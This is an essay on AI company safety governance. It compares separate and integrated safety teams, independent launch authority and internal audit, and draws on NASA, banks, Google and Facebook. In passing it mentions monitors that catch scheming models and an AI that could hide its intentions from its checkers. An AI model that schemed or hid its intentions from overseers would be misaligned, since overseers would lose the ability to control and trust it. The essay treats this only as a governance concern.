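The share of a company's researchers who work on safety depends on what counts as safety work. Company A could truthfully announce that 40% of its researchers work on safety, twice the share at Company B. A critic looking at the same staff could reply, also truthfully, that only 3% of Company A's researchers work on the risk that AI could kill everyone, and that Company B has twice as many people working on it.

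Real staff are harder to sort than this. A monitor for AI agents may catch both a criminal user and a scheming model, so someone who builds one could belong in either of the first two groups. If Company A counted such people under loss of control and Company B counted them under misuse, their headcounts would not be comparable even on the strictest definition.

### What companies would have to disclose

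A fair comparison would need the same facts from every company, for the same period:

- the number of full-time staff working on loss of control, on misuse and on reliability, and the total number of researchers;
- safety's share of research compute and of all compute over at least three months, with one rule for work that serves both safety and capability;
- how much compute safety teams asked for, and how much they got;
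- how many safety studies the company finished, and how many it kept secret;
- who can stop a training run or a release, how often safety staff asked for that, and what happened.

Companies could publish most of this without helping a competitor much. Percentages don't reveal how many chips a company has, and Anthropic has already published a percentage. The record of requests to stop would be the most sensitive and most informative item, because a company could do well on all the others while refusing every request for a delay.

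Someone outside the company would also have to check how it classified its projects, since managers have a reason to label borderline ones as safety. Anthropic plans to let its embedded evaluators monitor measures like the ones it published. The evaluators could classify a random sample of projects without seeing the company's labels, then publish how often their labels differed from the company's.

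## Separate unit or integrated work: the arguments and the record of other industries

A company could publish all of those figures and still have organised its safety staff badly. Staff who work apart from the teams that build models may learn about a problem too late to fix it, while staff inside those teams may start to judge risks like people with a launch date to meet. AI companies have tried both arrangements for only a few years, so the records of NASA, large banks and two internet companies are also useful.

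### The case for a dedicated team

Long-term research is easily neglected when it shares a manager with a product. Suppose one manager is responsible for a launch in six weeks and for a study of how to control models that may exist in five years. In any given week it is sensible to move people from the study to the launch, but after a year of this the study has made no progress. A dedicated team has its own head and budget, so someone would have to decide openly to stop the research.

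Outsiders can see that decision too. When OpenAI closed Superalignment, Salib argued that it was irresponsible for a company that had called its own work an existential threat ten months earlier to disband the team, however much it had learned since. He rejected the innocent explanation that the research had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike were talented enough to move to well-paid work on capabilities. His argument is weaker if the research continued elsewhere in the company, as OpenAI said it would. But if OpenAI had spread the same 25 people across its product groups from the beginning, it could have moved them to other work one at a time, and there would have been no closure for Salib to criticize.

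A separate team can also take bad news to an executive who isn't about to launch anything, and its head is accountable for how a warning is handled. TNW made this point about accountability in the case of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which regulators, reporters and employees could identify afterwards as responsible for a decision. If ten safety researchers worked in ten product groups, each might see only part of a problem and reasonably assume that someone else was combining their findings.

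Critics answer that a separate team is easy to ignore. Its members may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and developers can meet their deadlines without them. Superalignment had two senior leaders and a public pledge of compute, and managers still turned down its requests. Defenders reply that the team needed more power, and that the same researchers would have had even less claim on the company's chips if they had been spread across other teams. That is probably true of Superalignment, but Google DeepMind's safety team has lasted much longer while making itself more useful to the people who build Gemini. A separate team seems to work better when the rest of the company has a reason to want it.

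### The case for integration

Developers make many of the choices that affect safety long before anyone tests a finished model. They choose what to reward in training, which tools the model can use, and whether it has to write out its reasoning. A safety researcher who is present when the team chooses the rewards can object in a five-minute conversation. If the same researcher first sees the model three months later, fixing the problem may require another training run, and managers will want much stronger evidence before they pay for one.

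Integrated researchers also get early versions of the model and learn which results its developers don't trust. Developers are more likely to listen to a colleague who has helped them fix a fault than to a stranger. OpenAI gave similar reasons for its 2026 merger. TNW notes that many security organisations have moved risk analysis into engineering teams to put it close to the people building the system.

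The danger is that these researchers gradually adopt their manager's idea of an acceptable risk, even if nobody orders them to. If the manager decides their promotions and compute, they will learn which objections are welcome, and after a few launches that went well they may sincerely believe that the unwelcome ones were excessive.

Supporters of integration reply that a separate team also depends on the company, since its head usually answers to the same chief executive, who can cut the team's budget or close it. That limits what a separate team can do, but its head still has less reason to resist a delay than a manager who will personally miss a target if a launch slips. Supporters can also point out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical after its safety teams had joined research, though the company was then under unusual public scrutiny.

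### Where people work and who can stop a launch

A company can integrate its safety researchers with other teams and still keep the authority to stop a launch independent, although both sides of this argument tend to treat the two as a single decision. Most arguments for integration concern research, which benefits from early access and working closely with colleagues. The case for independence is mostly about the launch decision, which someone with a deadline is badly placed to make.

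| | No independent power to stop a launch | Independent power to stop a launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety research in a separate team** | OpenAI's Superalignment team; Google DeepMind's AGI safety team | Anthropic comes closest, with separate alignment teams and a Responsible Scaling Officer who can withhold approval |
| **Safety research inside the teams that build the system** | OpenAI since July 2026, in part | No AI company is known to do this; NASA's engineering authority since 2006 is similar |

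Anthropic's place in the table is generous, because its officer works for the company and might not prevail against the chief executive.

In the missing combination, safety researchers might sit with the developers, help plan the training and report to research managers. A launch office of perhaps eight people would report to a board committee, which would set the staff's pay and give the office its own compute. Researchers would have to send their test results to the office and their managers at the same time. The office would have to sign off on each model before its release.

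The weak point of this arrangement is that the office would rely on integrated researchers for most of what it knew, and they might soften a result before sending it. The office would therefore need enough compute and skill to repeat the most important tests, which would make it more expensive than a committee that reads reports. It would also need access to models used only inside the company, since a model can do harm there before anyone proposes a launch.

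### NASA's safety offices

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The accident investigation board thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. Safety staff attended the key meetings but were largely silent.

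NASA had safety offices that were separate on paper, but the shuttle programme paid for their services and so decided how much checking they did. At Johnson Space Center, one official held four roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to give an "independent" assessment of his own activities. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

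After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff continued to depend on NASA's programmes for money. In 1990 congressional auditors proposed paying all safety staff from a central budget. NASA still had not done so in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

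A safety unit can lose its independence without anyone closing it. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes a panel that NASA set up in 1981 to examine new hazards on the shuttle. Its members and chair came from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme first asked to send a few advisers, who later became members and then began to lead. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, one of the programme's own staff chaired the panel, and the programme office had taken it over. An uproar stopped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes. By then the panel reviewed only problems outside past experience, which excluded the foam that had been coming off the tank for years.

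These findings support an independent unit, but the board also criticised NASA for separating safety too much. It found that the engineers who studied the safety of the whole system worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld make the same distinction as the table above, arguing that safety staff need independence from project management "but not engineering".

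The board wanted NASA to learn from organisations that already worked this way. In the US Navy's reactor programme, the engineers who set technical requirements are responsible for safety, while other people manage cost and schedule. The programme had run its reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force launches. Launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets, and because the board picked organisations that had succeeded without counting those that had a similar structure and failed.

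### What NASA did with the recommendation

The board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive a technical requirement, and it would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. SpaceNews reported that Sean O'Keefe, NASA's administrator, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations when he chose Walter Cantrell, a retired admiral, to guide the work. By April 2005 NASA said it had designated an independently funded authority to enforce technical requirements, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005).

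NASA gave the authority to individual engineers rather than to a new department. On questions of human safety, each engineer had the same standing as a programme manager, and headquarters settled any dispute. This arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres.

Griffin divided the launch decision among three groups. Engineers certified that the requirements were strict enough for a safe flight. The programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. The engineers and the safety office could both reach the administrator without going through the programme. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes a later form of the arrangement. In it, these engineers belong to a centre's engineering department, whose managers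 assess their performance, and their funding is separate from that of the programme they check.

NASA kept the separate funding and reporting line that the old safety offices had lacked. Putting the authority back among ordinary engineers also dealt with the complaint that safety specialists were too far from the engineering. The change could still look like a retreat, because NASA had promised something more distinct.

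The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, without another fatal accident. We can't tell from that record whether the new structure worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 safely. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and started inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit.

### Banks before the 2008 crisis

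Banks offer better statistics because there are many of them and their losses are public. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined whether large American banking groups with strong, independent risk managers did better in the financial crisis. Their 2010 draft covered the 74 largest listed groups. They read company documents to see how each group organised its risk management, and combined what they found into an index. A group scored higher if, for example, it had a senior, well-paid chief risk officer and an experienced risk committee on its board.

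Groups that scored well before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better operating results and share returns, and lower tail risk (the danger of rare but very large losses). One possible reason, according to the draft, is that in 2006 the high scorers owned fewer of the mortgage securities that were about to collapse and traded less in derivatives that didn't appear on their balance sheets. Their risk managers may have kept them out of the worst markets while those markets were still profitable, which is the kind of restraint AI safety staff would need to achieve.

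An obvious alternative explanation is that cautious banks both hire strong risk managers and avoid bad loans. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the same groups from 2000 to 2008 and controlled for size, profits, chief executives' pay and any lasting differences between the groups. Risk was still lower where the index was higher. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* extended the period to 1995–2010 and found the same pattern when it compared each year's risk with the previous year's index.

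These methods rule out a simple version of the objection, in which some banks are always more careful than others, but they are less reliable when a bank changes. If a new chief executive decides to take fewer risks, she may appoint a powerful risk officer in March and sell the dangerous securities in June. The officer would then seem to have caused a sale that the chief executive had already planned. The authors used further statistical checks for problems of this kind, but strong risk managers were not assigned to banks at random.

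The distinction matters for anyone who wants to require such officers by law. After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to appoint a chief risk officer, who reports both to the chief executive and to a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* warns that a bank might obey such a rule and still treat it as "nothing more than a nuisance". An AI company could treat a requirement to appoint a head of safety the same way.

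The study measured how much standing the risk function had. It did not examine whether risk analysts should sit beside traders or on another floor. Its findings therefore bear on the launch-authority half of the problem, where they give moderate support for having a senior, independent officer.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's Ethical AI team studied harms such as bias, which differ from the danger of superintelligence. But like researchers who look for signs of a loss of control, its members had the job of criticising technology their employer wanted to sell.

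In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, helped write a paper on the risks of large language models, including biased training data and the energy needed for training. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying. That December Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much relevant work.

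Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a wider responsible AI group that included the team. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had overseen the team and supported Gebru, left that spring, and several other members left over the next year.

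The team had its own leaders and subject, but Google decided what it could publish and who worked there. Google's use of those powers led to the loss of both leaders, and the team that remained was a different one under the same name. Google never had to disband it. Google had a legitimate interest in the quality of its papers and the security of its files, but it could have protected both while letting someone outside the research division settle a dispute over a critical paper.

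### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team, led by Samidh Chakrabarti, worked on election misinformation and other political harms. In December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, Facebook dissolved it as a separate unit and moved its staff to other teams.

Frances Haugen, a member of the team who later gave thousands of internal documents to the press and regulators, told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that the company had acted as if the danger had passed with the election. Five weeks after the change, rioters attacked the US Capitol, and some had used Facebook to organise. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, denied that the company had abandoned the work. He said it had moved the team into a larger central organisation so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as health misinformation. OpenAI and its critics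 had nearly the same argument about Preparedness six years later.

The riot doesn't prove Haugen right. Facebook had relaxed some emergency election measures after the vote, and it could have done that with the team intact. Executives outside the team had always decided which of its larger proposals to adopt. The reorganisation had a clearer effect on Haugen herself, who said it was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest enough in safety. Dispersing such a team may save a company money, but it can also convince the people who care most about the problem that they will have to take it outside the company.

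### Three lines and an internal auditor

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, thinks AI companies should adopt the "three lines" model of risk management that most listed companies already use. He applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the people who make and sell a product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is risk specialists, who support and challenge the first. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the first two are managing risk properly and report to the board instead of to management.

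Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors are what AI companies most obviously lack. A board's directors usually work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's directors had that complaint about Altman before they fired him in 2023. An internal auditor tells directors how far to trust the risk officer's account of how dangerous a model is.

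For example, suppose risk staff report that a model failed 95 of 100 hacking tasks. An auditor finds that they gave the model ten minutes for each task, while a real attacker could let it run for a week. The score is accurate, but it should not reassure the board much.

Schuett also wants auditors to check which dangers a company never tests for, and to sit in on meetings where developers interpret their own results. The auditors could find out whether staff follow the intent of the company's safety framework or only complete its formal steps. This would be valuable because a framework can require a very expensive pause, which gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough.

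A worried employee could also go to the auditors. They would be independent of management but still inside the company, so the employee could discuss confidential details with them. That might have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, since much of the dispute over their dismissal was about their contact with outsiders.

Schuett acknowledges several drawbacks. An audit takes up researchers' time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it launched GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have delayed the launch by further weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, so a company would have to train some of its own.

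The more basic limit is that an internal auditor cannot stop a launch, only inform the board, which then has to act. If directors are unwilling to confront the chief executive, better information will mostly make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know.

As of 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function of this kind, though Schuett acknowledges that one might exist without public knowledge. Anthropic had a team that tried to demonstrate how its alignment methods could fail. Such testing is a useful part of an auditor's job, but an audit function also needs to report directly to the board.

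Schuett hoped the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI might eventually include internal audit. The version published in July 2025 asks companies that sign its safety chapter to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and gives a head of internal audit as one example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, but Meta declined. There is still no public evidence on whether such a post makes an AI company safer, because the idea is too new and nobody has studied AI developers as Ellul and Yerramilli studied banks.

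### Where the comparisons fail

An independent safety officer needs something to measure. After the Columbia accident, investigators tested how well the shuttle's wing panels withstood an impact, and banks can count the borrowers who have stopped paying. But researchers have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would stay under control.

Unclear evidence makes independence more important and harder to keep. The decision to release a model then depends on somebody's judgment, and it matters a great deal whether that person has a launch date to meet. But an officer who blocks a model on judgment alone can't easily show that it would have done harm. If rivals release similar models and nothing terrible happens, colleagues will conclude that the officer was wrong, and the next refusal will be harder to defend.

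AI developers also have few accidents to learn from. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare dozens of banks through a crisis that hurt some much more than others. Even NASA had too few flights to show whether its reorganisation had worked. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so developers depend heavily on forecasts, which Schuett considers less reliable than estimates based on past data. Developers can learn about weaker systems from the incidents of 2026, but those incidents may teach them little about a system that could hide its intentions from everyone checking it.

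NASA's shuttles had lost foam for over twenty years and come home safely, so managers came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. An AI company with a long run of harmless releases could become overconfident in the same way. The lesson may apply even more strongly to AI, because each new model is more capable than the earlier ones that were harmless.

The last difference is that AI companies face less outside pressure than banks or NASA. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's risk management and order changes, so a risk officer who loses an argument inside the bank may still have a regulator's support. NASA left its safety offices dependent on the programmes for years, even though Congress funded the shuttle and several official reviews identified what to fix. Schuett thinks AI companies will eventually need regulation, because otherwise they "grade their own homework". California requires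 large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain major changes, but lets each company choose who can stop a launch. A company that set up an independent launch office could therefore abolish it later, as long as it published the change.
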